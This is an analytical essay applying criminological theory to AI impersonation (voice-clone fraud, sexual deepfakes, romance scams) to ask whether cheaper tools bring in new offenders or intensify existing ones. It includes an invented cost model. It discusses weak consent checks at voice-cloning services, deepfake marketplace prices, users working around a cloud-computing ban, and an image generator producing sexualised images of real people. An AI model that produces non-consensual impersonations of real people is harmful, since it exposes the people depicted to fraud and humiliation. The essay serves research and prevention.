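# Does Cheaper Impersonation Change Who Commits It and Why?

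## Impersonation and the criminology of opportunity

AI impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to produce speech, images, video or text that presents itself as, or depicts, a real person without that person's consent. People impersonated one another long before computers, with forged letters, imitated voices and doctored photographs, but a convincing fake used to take talent, practice or money. Now almost anyone can make one. This could change the crimes that rely on such fakes, from fraud to sexual humiliation, in two ways. Existing offenders may commit more of them, or people who never committed them may start, perhaps for different reasons.

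In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for Britain's Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) drew the same distinction for shops, arguing that a shop that makes stealing easy encourages more people to steal and helps each thief steal more efficiently. The first is an entry effect, in which offences rise because new people commit them, and the second is an intensity effect, in which offences rise because existing offenders commit more.

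The difference affects how to forecast the threat and how to reduce it. Forecasting only what current offenders would do with better tools is natural, since police and banks know something about them, but it misses any teenagers, former partners and dismissed employees the tools bring in, few of whom appear in the files on organised fraud. Arresting a few prolific fraudsters does a good deal to counter an intensity effect but very little about thousands of people who each offend once.

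### Fakes that deceive and fakes that need not

Impersonation takes several forms. A voice clone is synthetic speech that copies a particular person's voice. Software can also swap one person's face for another's in a photograph or video call, or fabricate a whole body, often a naked one. A language model can imitate the way someone writes. An impostor may combine all of these in a fake account under another person's name, but an account that uses only a stolen photograph and a name involves no AI and falls outside the definition.

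The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. These frauds are deceptive impersonation, in which the offender needs somebody to believe that the fake is real.

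A sexual deepfake, a fabricated nude or sexual image or video of a real person, need not deceive anybody to do harm. A boy who makes a naked picture of a classmate and passes it round harms her even if he tells his friends it is fake. Bengio and colleagues point out that some AI-generated content does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic, so tools that detect fakes cannot deal with the whole problem.

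The distinction also affects what anyone can learn about offenders. The best data on who commits AI impersonation concern sexual deepfakes, because schools often find out which pupil made the picture and researchers can ask people in anonymous surveys what they have made. Victims of cloned-voice calls usually don't know who called and may be too embarrassed to report it. Findings about the pictures may not apply to the frauds. A would-be fraudster still has to keep up a lie in conversation and collect the money. Someone who makes a picture to show his friends does neither, so a tool that makes the picture may remove the only obstacle he faced.

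### Routine activity theory and the missing offender

The most useful ideas here come from a branch of criminology that studies crimes more than criminals. In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed what is now usually called routine activity theory. They began with predatory crimes such as burglary and argued that three things have to come together at one time and place: a likely offender, a suitable target, and the absence of a capable guardian. A capable guardian is any person or system whose presence discourages an offence. Felson and Clarke stress that this is seldom a police officer. It can be a neighbour or a doorman, who often doesn't realise they have prevented a crime. They prefer "target" to "victim" because the target can be an object, such as a television, whose owner is normally out when the burglar takes it.

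Cohen and Felson's idea explained well why burglary became much more common in America and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. More women took full-time paid work, which left more homes empty in the daytime, and transistors and plastics made more household goods light enough to carry. According to Felson and Clarke, the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale. This explanation doesn't assume that potential burglars became more numerous or more motivated, because Cohen and Felson took the likely offender as given and studied the other conditions for crime.

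Cohen and Felson's three elements fit a fraudulent call with a cloned voice quite well. The target is the savings of the person who picks up. The guardian might be a bank clerk who asks why she wants to empty her account, or the son whose voice was cloned, if she can reach him on his own phone. The target and the guardian explain a good deal about why the call works or fails, but not whether the caller was already a fraudster the year before. Cohen and Felson held only the offender fixed, and the question about cheaper impersonation is about the offender.

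Recent work that applies the theory to AI has not filled this gap. Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, sorted reported attacks, with and without AI, by offender, target and missing guardian, and raised the reasonable definitional question of whether an AI system that runs an attack with little human input might itself count as the "motivated offender". But the scheme's three kinds of offender (an individual hacker, a criminal group and an AI attacker) do not show whether the person behind the attack had done anything like it before. Dzuba also writes that AI lowers the barrier to entry for cybercriminals, but supports this with a list of tasks that AI automates, which does not show who has started using the tools.

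### How people come to offend

Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke's rational choice perspective, developed in the 1980s, supplied part of what Cohen and Felson left out. It assumes that offenders want ordinary things, such as money, sex or excitement, and turn to crime when it looks like the better way to get them. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, divide offenders' decisions into two stages. Involvement decisions concern whether a person is ready to commit a certain kind of crime at all. They depend on what he wants, which lawful and unlawful means he knows of, whether he could manage them, and whether he has moral objections. Event decisions come afterwards and concern the place, time, target and escape for a particular offence. People compare kinds of crime by weighing the opportunities, costs and benefits of each, which Cornish and Clarke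 (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, called its "choice-structuring properties".

A cheap tool can affect decisions at either stage. It gives someone who already lives by fraud a better instrument, which changes his event decisions. Someone else may have wanted for months to humiliate a former partner without knowing of a way he could manage. The tool changes his involvement decision, and he becomes an offender.

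Cornish and Clarke admit that situational crime prevention has tended to treat motivation as a "given" and work on the event, while relying on an unstated picture of the offender. They describe three ideal types. Anti-social predators have few scruples and seek out situations for what they offer, and most early work had them in mind. Mundane offenders are basically law-abiding people who do things they can excuse, such as speeding or fiddling their expenses. Provoked offenders react to an insult or to pressure. Newcomers to impersonation could well be mundane offenders, since a person who would never rob anyone might still make a fake picture of a colleague and call it a joke. If so, they may also be easier to discourage, since according to Cornish and Clarke a mundane offender's readiness to offend is always provisional.

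Cornish and Clarke added the provoked offender to their scheme in the course of an argument with the criminologist Richard Wortley. Wortley held that situations not only offer chances to people who already want to offend but can also prompt, pressure, permit or provoke people who had no such intention. Cornish and Clarke answered that almost everyone brings wants of their own to a situation ("Offenders are not clockwork toys waiting to be motivated"), and that a blatant temptation mostly shows a person a criminal way to satisfy a want he already has. The same disagreement applies to an app that offers to undress anyone in a photograph. On Wortley's view the app could create the wish as well as supply the means, while on Cornish and Clarke's the wish was already there. Either way the result is a new offender, so counting new offenders will not show which view is right.

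In 1994, Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* added another tool, the crime script, which sets out the steps of an offence in order, from preparation to escape or payment. He borrowed the idea from cognitive scientists, who had described what people know about eating out as a script (enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, pay, leave). The script for professional car theft runs from the theft itself through concealment, disguise and marketing to disposal, and somebody might intervene at any step.

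Crime scripts show how much of a crime remains to be done when the fake is free to make. A fraudster who uses a voice clone still has to pick someone to call, know enough about the family to sound right, hold the conversation, collect the money and avoid arrest. If AI supplies only the voice, it helps people who can already do the rest. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it to himself has hardly anything else to do. The same technology should therefore let far more newcomers make private sexual deepfakes than commit voice-clone fraud, so a finding about "deepfakes" in general would probably be of little use.

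### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention applies these theories by changing the settings in which people offend, rather than trying to reform offenders. Felson and Clarke list four aims: to increase the effort and risks of a crime, reduce its rewards and remove excuses for it. In 2003, Cornish and Clarke incorporated some of Wortley's points, adding the reduction of provocations as a fifth aim and expanding the list of techniques from 16 to 25. For impersonation, a company might raise the effort by refusing to clone a voice without proof of consent, or raise the risk by keeping records of who made what. Removing a fake image quickly takes away some of the reward, and a plain notice that making such images is a crime takes away an excuse.

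None of this requires knowing who the offenders are. Cornish counts that among the method's attractions, and Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* quotes an early definition by Clarke in which the measures work on risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". But a scheme can then succeed without anyone learning who would otherwise have committed the crimes.

Clarke recalls that his critics thought opportunity only decided when and where a crime took place. Blocking it would therefore only cause displacement, in which the offender moves to another method, target, place or offence. If they had been right, cheaper impersonation would lead existing offenders to switch to AI, and its use in crime would rise without necessarily increasing the number of crimes or criminals. Clarke and Felson came to hold that opportunity does cause crime, and much of the later research supports them, but a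 switch of tools could still explain the use of AI in any particular offence.

### The claim in four premises

AI researchers reached the idea of an entry effect differently, by reasoning from the properties of AI systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) argued that once somebody has built a system that does a task cheaply, others can copy it and run it many times. So more people can carry out a given attack, those who already could can attack more often, and targets that were once not worth the trouble become worthwhile. The report's main example was spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a message for one particular victim, often posing as a friend or colleague. This used to need skilled labour, but it suggested that with AI the attacker might not even have to speak the victim's language.

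They also argued that AI may make people willing to carry out attacks that they could have carried out before but held back from, because it can make attackers harder to trace and put psychological distance between them and their victims. As evidence that distance matters, they noted that military drone operators, who must still watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress. But drone warfare is very different from impersonation. A man who fakes pictures of his former wife is not psychologically distant from her, and his feelings about her may be his whole reason for doing it.

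Brundage and colleagues were right about the technology. They saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices should not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings, and the 80% figure suggests that for many listeners these voices nearly have. They had no data on offenders, because the only publicly known attacks with AI at the time were experiments by security researchers. Eight years later, Bengio and colleagues could state the point about cost as a finding. They report that many tools are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and allow anonymous use, and so have "substantially lowered the barrier to creating harmful synthetic content at scale". This finding does not establish whether more people commit crimes with that content, and Bengio and colleagues say that the lack of systematic data makes it hard to assess how much AI adds to the risk.

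The full claim that cheaper impersonation changes who offends and why needs four premises. A barrier here is anything a willing person must overcome to offend, whether money, time, skill, contacts, risk or moral reluctance.

1. Barriers kept willing people out. Before the tools arrived, some people wanted to impersonate someone, for gain or spite or amusement, and did not because of what it would have taken.
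2. AI lowers those barriers, and not merely some others. Cheaper fakes let nobody in if what stopped people was the difficulty of moving stolen money.
3. The people it lets in differ from those already there, in age, skill, motive or relationship to the victim. Criminologists would call the result a composition effect.
4. The change in the figures is real, and does not come from changes in what victims report or whom the police pursue.

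The claim can fail at any of these points. If cost wasn't keeping anyone out, a cheap tool produces at most an intensity effect, with existing offenders committing more impersonation. If newcomers did arrive but resemble the existing offenders, there are more criminals, but the forecasters' description of them is still accurate. The premise about motives is probably the hardest to check, because court records and surveys can establish an offender's age much more reliably than his reasons.

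Reliance on reported incidents is a problem throughout this evidence. Bengio and colleagues present an OECD count of reported events involving AI-generated content, and the monthly number has risen significantly since 2021. The rise could come from more offenders, but also from the same offenders committing more offences, journalists taking more interest, or police officers starting to write "deepfake" on files they would once have marked as ordinary fraud. Telling these explanations apart requires data that follow people over time, or at least record whether a suspect had offended before.

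## Which barriers to impersonation AI has lowered

Cheaper fakes can bring in new offenders only if the barrier AI lowered is the one that was stopping them. The word "cost" is too broad for checking this because it covers both the price of a fake picture and the nerve needed to use it.

Ekblom and Tilley (2000) argued in *Going equipped* that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources for it, and they called a person who has them "the resourceful offender". An unlocked car, for example, is an opportunity only for someone who can drive. Criminologists had mostly studied resources to explain motives, as when poverty gives someone a reason to steal. Ekblom and Tilley instead asked what resources a given crime requires, who already has them, and how social and technical change spreads them to others. AI tools are a resource of this kind, and they have spread quickly.

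A general crime script for impersonation has seven steps: choosing a person to copy, gathering samples, making the fake, delivering it, keeping up any exchange that follows, gaining something from it and avoiding being traced. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, divides AI fraud into eight stages, only one of which is making the fake voice or face. Three others involve handling the victim: moving them between email, video and messaging, pressuring them, and leaving them no time to check. Ashraf also assumes the attacker already has the organisation to run an operation for several days and hide the proceeds abroad. That fits his main example, the gang that used a video meeting full of fake colleagues in January 2024 to get about HK$200 million out of a finance worker in Hong Kong, but not a newcomer who may have only the fake.

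### Choosing a person and gathering samples

Impersonating someone used to take either a talent for mimicry or a lot of material. On MrDeepFakes, the most prominent site for making and trading sexual deepfakes, experienced members told beginners to collect 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of one person's face. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), a study of the site's public pages in October and November 2023, found that members usually shared such collections free. But this helped only with people whose pictures someone had already collected, since only 8% of the 326 requests for a new collection produced a link. An actress would therefore have been an easier target than a neighbour even without the site's rule that only celebrities could appear there.

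By then some newer software needed far fewer pictures, and a few developers claimed that one was enough. Members found the results good for simple videos and poor for complicated ones. Voice copying has changed in a similar way. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a move from early neural systems, which developers had to train on each speaker, to systems that need no such training. NBC Miami reported in March 2025 that a few seconds of audio can be enough, and an ordinary social media clip provides that much.

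AI can now copy a face from one picture instead of thousands. This matters for the mix of offenders, because a vengeful former partner or a pupil with a grudge wants to copy a particular private person, and most private people have at least one picture of their face online, but few have thousands. Fraudsters gain less from the change, because someone posing as a grandson still has to find out that the grandson exists, what the family calls him and what his grandmother's phone number is. A language model can help find these details, but only if somebody has posted them publicly.

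### The price of a fake picture

AI has changed the making of the fake more than any other step. One MrDeepFakes moderator, discussing a scene too complicated for deepfake software, guessed that a visual-effects professional would charge $500 to $1,500 and need at least two weeks. That gives a rough idea of what a convincing fake video cost without AI.

The early software was free but hard to use. Half of the threads in the forum's sections on sexual deepfake videos were about troubleshooting. The software also needed a powerful graphics card, which some members said they could not afford, and many rented or borrowed computing power online. When Google banned the training of deepfakes on its free cloud service in May 2022, members complained of interruptions and looked for ways around the ban. The researchers concluded that such measures make the abuse harder and more expensive, perhaps by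 enough to turn away people with less money or skill, but do not end it.

Anyone who could not make a video could order one. In the 58 posts that named a price, sellers asked $87.50 on average. About a third of the quoted prices were $100 or more, and moderators warned buyers to expect poor work for less than about $50. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) quote a much cheaper offer from the second quarter of 2023, for fake nude pictures at $1 each or $75 for 90.

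These figures do not show a collapse in prices, because the $87.50 is an average for videos, the $1 is from a single advertisement for still pictures, and both date from 2023 or earlier. The MrDeepFakes researchers could not tell whether prices had changed, because most haggling took place in private. The figures do suggest that money alone kept few adults out even then, since a man determined to humiliate somebody could usually find $87.50. But he also had to know that the forum existed, tell a stranger what he wanted and wait for the result. All of this would have been harder for a fourteen-year-old with no means of paying online, so a free app probably removes more barriers for him than for the man.

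Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of such pictures to measure how well AI companies' safeguards work. They reason that a seller can charge even $1 only while some customers cannot easily make the picture themselves. This is a good idea, but it stops working if the safeguards fail completely, because customers then make the pictures themselves and there are no sales to record. Something like this happened in early 2026, when the image generator built into the social network X produced sexualised pictures of real people for ordinary users, whose activity would not have shown up in forum prices.

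### The price of a voice, and the checks on cloning one

In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed products from six companies and found that four had not taken basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. Testers could easily make a clone from publicly available audio at those four, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). NBC Miami reported that customers of those four only had to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed. Four of the six services made clones for free, and the other two charged $1 and $5.

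One of the free services had the most effective check, which required customers to record a specific statement of consent. A cloner who wanted to avoid this check could use another free service.

Consumer Reports asked companies to adopt a technical check of the speaker's consent. Some already had other safeguards. One provider pointed to its customer screening and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* (2025), a trade press article. Blocking famous voices makes political fakes harder, but it does not protect a private person whose former husband has a recording of her voicemail greeting.

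Consent checks had not become standard by late 2026. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a new Turkish speech service, reports that the service's instant clones depend entirely on the user's statement that the speaker agreed. Its professional clones require a live reading that matches the speaker. The service keeps a record of each statement but does not yet watermark the audio. This is one company, and an unusually frank one, but the 2026 survey also describes consent checks and watermarks as safeguards that developers are still exploring.

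Some cloning software runs without a provider that could make users tick a box first. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) released a voice-cloning model, with its training code, that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Installing a model still takes more effort than opening a website, which may deter a bored teenager, but the need for a graphics card, which kept out some MrDeepFakes members, is no longer an obstacle to cloning voices.

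### Delivering the fake and keeping up the exchange

An impostor still needs a phone number, an account or an acquaintance to get the fake in front of someone, just as before AI. A pupil who fakes a picture of a classmate already has an audience in the group chat, but a fraudster has to build or buy access to strangers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the romance scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia, where workers spend weeks winning a stranger's affection before steering them into a fake investment. The scammers often set up their social media profiles with bought identities that cost $70 to $100, at least fourteen times the price of the most expensive voice clone in the Consumer Reports test.

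Keeping up a conversation with a victim used to require a quick liar with plenty of time who spoke the victim's language. AI has lowered this barrier considerably. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a language model, and participants complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operator. The sample is small and participants' savings were not at stake, but the result makes it hard to argue that the conversation still requires a talented person. The safety filters the researchers tested flagged none of the scam conversations, which look like ordinary friendliness. These scammers mostly play invented characters, so the scams often fall outside AI impersonation as defined here, but someone posing as a real person must keep up a lie in much the same way.

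It is less clear that this lets new offenders in. The syndicates already did without talent by training people with no experience and giving their workers, many of them trafficked, scripts to copy and paste. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% did the scripted work of finding victims and gaining their trust, while the other 13% managed the operation, took and laundered the money, and ran the technology. A language model could replace most of the 87%, an intensity effect that would save a syndicate a great deal of money and let it run more conversations at once. A lone beginner with the same model could do the scripted work of a large staff, but would still have no one to do the work of the 13%.

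A cloned voice is also only one part of a telephone fraud. Axios reports that Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from his "son", who said in tears that he had been in a car accident with a pregnant woman and was in jail. Schildhorn was then told to wire money to a man who claimed to be the son's attorney. The fraud failed because his real son called before he could send it. Even if the voice was a perfect copy, the fraudsters also needed a plausible attorney and somewhere for the money to go.

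### Getting paid and getting away

AI has done least to lower the barrier of receiving stolen money. A fraudster needs an account that the police cannot easily connect to him and a way to move the money on before the bank freezes it. Workers in the compounds had to hand a victim over to senior staff once they had won the victim's trust, so even these full-time fraudsters did not learn how to receive and move the money. Hughes and colleagues describe cashing out as one of the dull logistical jobs that limit the growth of many criminal businesses. They found nobody on the forums selling AI services to automate it, though such a tool could exist without being advertised there.

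The second premise therefore holds only partly for fraud, but much better for sexual deepfakes and for impersonation meant to hurt or amuse, which don't require a way to collect money.

AI has changed the risk of arrest in less obvious ways. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance scams. If that is roughly right, AI had little risk left to remove, and fear of arrest can't have kept most people out unless they overestimated the risk. AI may still protect existing syndicates by replacing workers. Police can raid the compounds where workers live, and workers who escape can talk about them, as 115 low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, did to the researchers.

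Beginners may be more likely to be caught than before. Hughes and colleagues note that the police could monitor what people do on commercial chatbots, and a provider that stores a consent statement with each cloned voice has a record of who made the clone. But Bengio and colleagues reported that many tools allow anonymous use. Neither point matters much for a boy who makes a fake picture of a classmate and shows it around, since everyone in the class knows who made it.

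### Reluctance and initiation

Moral reluctance is a barrier that does not appear in any price list. Kshetri's cost-benefit model of abusive deepfakes, which the MrDeepFakes study cites, counts psychological costs alongside money and time, and an AI tool could reduce them. The tool can distance the offender from the victim, as Brundage and colleagues had in mind, and also from other people who might disapprove.

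Ordering a fake from a person means telling that person what you want. On MrDeepFakes, a moderator warned a buyer who asked for a video of himself that some makers would want solid evidence that it really was him. In practice, human sellers were a weak check. Two buyers asked for videos of people they knew, a girl one of them liked and the other's partner, and both got replies from verified sellers. The buyer who asked for a video of his partner later reported that he had it within a week, made from a few photos. Still, those buyers had to put the request in writing to strangers who could have refused or reported them. Someone who uses an app on his own phone tells nobody. The app removes the embarrassment of asking, but it does not change a reluctance to hurt the person depicted. Excuses can also weaken a person's reluctance, and a few buyers on the forum spoke of the videos as art.

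The other barrier is that people usually learn crime from other people. Hughes and colleagues argue that reports of chatbots teaching beginners to hack are overstated, because newcomers to cybercrime forums value company and a sense of belonging as much as information. Similarly, the main guide on MrDeepFakes had two million views, and members spent much of their time solving one another's technical problems.

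With an easy tool, people no longer have to find a forum, be accepted there and follow its guide, so more of them may make a fake. But they also miss what regular members pick up, including the idea that making fakes is a normal hobby, so they may be more likely to stop after one or two. The result would be many people who each offend rarely. In fraud, a beginner can get a script from a chatbot, but he still needs other criminals for practical help, such as an introduction to a money launderer who will trust him.

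### What trust and safety staff expect

People who work on online abuse expect newcomers. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five day-long workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts in child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. One of the scams experts expected to see "more individual fraudsters coming out", including people who had never been fraudsters and would try it because it was so easy. Others in the workshops pointed out that ready-made software kits had already let more people into scams.

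Another scams expert said that scammers were "doing it more because now it's easier for them", which describes an intensity effect. Workshop participants made both predictions, sometimes using the same phrase about lower barriers to entry. The workshops could not show which was right, because Kelley and colleagues gathered opinions and did not count offenders. Most of them are researchers at Google, which hosted the workshops. They gave each group a presentation on generative AI before asking how attackers might use it, and they acknowledge that the design may have influenced the answers.

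The experts' expectations are most convincing where they match the crime script. In the hate and harassment workshop, one participant recalled that making a fake picture used to take photo-editing software, expertise and time, and another said that the targets now include teachers and pupils as well as celebrities. Participants also worried about teenagers using apps that undress people in photographs. In these cases the tools have removed most of what the offence used to require, but they have not done the same for fraud, which the scams expert imagined newcomers taking up.

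## How a fall in cost could change offenders and their motives

The number of offences in a year equals the number of offenders multiplied by the average number each commits. If offences rise after a tool gets cheaper, new people may have started offending (the entry effect), existing offenders may be committing more offences (the intensity effect), or both. Entry doesn't always change the mix of offenders (the composition effect), because the newcomers may resemble existing offenders. The mix can also change without entry, for example when police arrest most of the professionals and leave the amateurs.

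A small model shows how these effects interact, and how someone who looks at only one kind of figure can miss what has happened.

### A model of who offends

Suppose that the net value of an impersonation to a potential offender is what they would gain, in money or satisfaction, minus the penalty they expect (how bad getting caught would be, multiplied by the chance of it) and any reluctance they feel. They offend if this value exceeds C, the cost in money, time and trouble of producing the fake by the cheapest route open to them.

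These are the person's own estimates and may be badly wrong. Felson and Clarke's account of rational choice likewise allows that offenders rarely know everything they stand to gain or lose, and that they think more about the immediate pleasure, or the chance that somebody will stop them on the spot, than about eventual punishment.

In this invented example, 25,000 people would gain something from impersonating someone. Of these, 1,000 want money, 4,000 have a grudge, and 20,000 are curious or want some amusement. The net value of the act is spread evenly within each group, from $0 to $2,000 for those who want money, $0 to $500 for those with a grudge, and $0 to $100 for the rest. If impersonation costs C, the number who offend in a group of N people whose highest net value is M is N × (1 − C/M), or zero if C is above M.

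| Motive | People | Highest net value | Offenders at C = $400 | Offenders at C = $50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 1,000 | $2,000 | 800 | 975 |
| Grudge | 4,000 | $500 | 800 | 3,600 |
| Curiosity or amusement | 20,000 | $100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| All | 25,000 | | 1,600 | 14,575 |

In the model, cutting the price from $400 to $50 reduces the share of offenders who want money from half to 7%, although nobody's preferences change. A fall in price adds only people whose net value lies between the new price and the old one. Most of the money-seekers were already offending at $400, so the cheaper tool adds only 175 of them, compared with 2,800 people with a grudge and 10,000 who are curious.

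This result depends heavily on the figure of 20,000 curious people. But with only 200 of them, the money-seekers' share would still fall from half to 21%, because there are so many more grudges to act on. The highest net value that curious people place on the amusement matters too. If nobody thought it worth more than $40, no curious people would enter at $50, and a further cut to $10 would then bring in 15,000 of the original 20,000. So the price may fall a long way with little visible effect on who offends, until a small further cut brings in many new offenders.

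The newcomers are also the least committed offenders. Raising the cost from $50 to $100 would drive out all 10,000 curious people, 400 of those with a grudge and only 25 money-seekers. Clarke describes a similar real case. As Germany enforced its motorcycle helmet law in stages from 1980, motorcycle thefts fell sharply, with little consistent sign that thieves had switched to cars or bicycles. Thieves who planned ahead could bring a helmet, so the likely explanation is that many thefts were unplanned and a rider without a helmet had become conspicuous.

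### Counting offenders and counting offences

Suppose the tool also makes the money-seekers more productive, so that each commits 100 acts at $50, up from 10 at $400, while everyone else still commits one. Money-seekers then commit 8,000 of the 8,800 acts (91%) at $400 and 97,500 of 111,100 (88%) at $50. There would be far more acts, still mostly for money, even though the typical offender would now be someone who wanted to see what the tool could do.

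Because the money-seekers commit more acts each, the count of acts hides the change in who offends. If they had stayed at 10 acts each, their share of acts would have fallen to 42%. Instead, the 800 people who were already offending for money account for 72,000 of the 102,300 extra acts. The 12,800 newcomers motivated by a grudge or idle curiosity make up nearly all the new offenders but commit an eighth of the extra acts.

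Whether to count acts or offenders depends on who needs the count. A bank that has to stop fraudulent calls needs the number of acts, while a school or police force deciding how to deal with the people who made the fakes needs to know how many there are and what kind of people they are.

Most of the available figures count acts rather than offenders. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) analysed about 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from roughly a year on each side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards. This is a sensible method when an experiment isn't possible, but, like the OECD's count of incidents, it can't separate new offenders from existing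 offenders doing more, since one person can use thousands of addresses. Their theory includes both, as they argue that technology magnifies what people already intend and that AI lowers the barriers for aspiring cybercriminals. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in the same month as ChatGPT's release, which gave people other reasons to report losses.

### The cost of collecting the money

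The model so far understates fraudsters' costs because it includes the cost of making the fake but not the cost of collecting the money, the step that AI has done least to make easier. As Herley (2012) wrote in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, "few programs output cash".

Suppose collecting the money costs $600, whatever the fake costs. A money-seeker then needs a net value above $1,000 when the fake costs $400, and above $650 when it costs $50. The number of money offenders rises from 500 to 675, the same increase of 175 as before, because net values are evenly spread. The price of the fake falls by seven-eighths, but the fraudster's total cost falls by only about a third. Even a free fake would bring the number to no more than 700, because the cost of collecting would keep out the other 300.

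The same $600 would exclude everyone else in the model, since no grudge is worth more than $500 and no joke more than $100. Entry is therefore strongest for impersonations that don't involve collecting money. In the model, a service that collected money cheaply for beginners could also bring more newcomers into fraud than any improvement in voice cloning.

### What it means for motives to change

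People who say that AI has changed the motives for impersonation may mean that different people now do it. In the model, the average motive shifts from money towards amusement because the mix of offenders changes, even though no individual's motive does. Checking this requires comparable samples of offenders from before and after the fall in cost. Court files are a poor source because police don't catch fraudsters and schoolchildren at the same rate.

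They may instead mean that the tool itself supplies a motive, as Wortley's view of situations allows. Someone with no grudge against a colleague tries an undressing app on her picture just to see whether it works. In terms of the model, the app has raised the net value of the act to him as well as lowering its cost, and some of the 20,000 curious people would not have been curious without the app. This is much harder to establish, because it requires knowing what a person would have wanted without the tool, and someone with a worse motive would also claim to have been only curious. Timing would be one indirect sign. Novelty wears off, so offences from curiosity should cluster in the weeks after a person first meets a tool and then decline, while offences from grudges should continue at whatever rate people fall out with one another.

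The third possibility is that people put an old act to a new use. Felson and Clarke point out that car theft covers joyriding, stealing a car to sell, to break up for parts or to use in another crime, and taking one to get home. The legal offence is the same, but the thieves have different motives and choose different cars. In the same way, someone could clone a voice to get money out of a grandmother, or to fabricate an abusive voicemail that gets a rival suspended from his job. Felson and Clarke also note that offenders are not pure specialists and may shift their attention from one day to the next, so a new use need not involve a new offender. Once someone has made a fake, he can use it again without having to make another, so the gain from a further use only has to outweigh its risks and his reluctance. A man who made a sexual picture for himself may later notice that he could threaten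 somebody with it.

These changes need different responses. If the app made someone curious, taking down its advertisements may remove both the wish to impersonate and the means. It would do little to stop a former husband who already wanted revenge.

### Whether everyone has a price

The model assumes that everybody places some net value on impersonation, so anyone whose value is above zero will commit it if the cost is low enough. Criminologists disagree about whether this assumption is true.

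Clarke's account comes closest to the model. In 2012, looking back on more than three decades of research, he argued that people already disposed to crime commit more of it when they meet more opportunities. They may then look for still more, and in some cases easy opportunities allow them to live off crime. People with no such disposition can also be drawn in when criminal opportunities multiply, and generally law-abiding people may take up one specific kind of crime if they regularly meet easy chances to commit it, especially at work. Clarke's account therefore predicts an intensity effect among existing offenders and an entry effect among everyone else. Many of the new offenders should have clean records and continue to behave well in other respects. Since Clarke refers to regular exposure, someone who sees an app in his feed every day may be more likely to use it than someone who would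 have to look for it.

The evidence for the claim about law-abiding people is weaker than for the rest of Clarke's case. Felson and Clarke cite an American study from the 1920s in which researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time. In another experiment, researchers dropped stamped, addressed letters in the street, and people were less likely to post the ones that contained money. Neither experiment gave anyone the chance to hurt a person they knew. Clarke says that the study of children dealt with minor misbehaviour in artificial settings, far from crime in general, and accepts that his claims need stronger evidence.

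Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi's self-control theory, set out in 1990, attributes crime mainly to a lack of self-control, the ability to forgo acts that bring immediate pleasure but cause trouble later. Parents and other carers shape self-control early in life, and the differences between people then persist, affecting school, work, health and relationships as well as crime. According to the summary of the theory in *Violence Under Control*, a study of women convicted of violent crimes, most offenders do not weigh risks and benefits carefully. They fail to resist an opportunity because they consider only what it offers them now.

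Under self-control theory, a cheap tool should mostly attract impulsive people who already play truant, drink too much or pick fights. Speed should matter more to them than price. MrDeepFakes members needed patience to use their software, but an app that works in a minute removes that barrier. The theory therefore predicts a composition effect in which patient hobbyists give way to impulsive people with a history of other misconduct. Future penalties would deter these people less than they would deter Clarke's law-abiding newcomers, because impulsive people think less about the future. The theory is vaguer about how many people would enter. Gottfredson and Hirschi held that crime needs an opportunity as well as low self-control, but *Bullying and Substance Use in Early Adolescence* notes that they did not specify how to measure opportunity or how the two are related.

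Situational action theory, which the Cambridge criminologist Per-Olof Wikström has developed since the late 1990s, is the most direct challenge to the model. It treats crimes as breaches of moral rules. The Centre for Analytic Criminology's *Situational Action Theory*, a summary from Wikström's own research centre, describes a "moral filter", in which a person's own morals and the norms of the setting together determine which actions the person sees as options. Someone who is angry with a colleague but never thinks of faking a picture of her makes no decision that the cost of the picture or the penalties could affect.

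In the model, this means multiplying each group by the share of its members to whom the act occurs as an option. If a quarter of the 20,000 curious people see faking someone as a thing one might do, 2,500 of them offend at $50, and the other 15,000 stay out even if the tool is free. The share can also change while the price stays the same. If the pupils in a school come to treat such pictures as a joke, more of them will see making one as an option, and the number of offenders will rise. An advertisement might have a similar effect by giving people the idea, though a person whose morals clearly rule it out would be largely unaffected.

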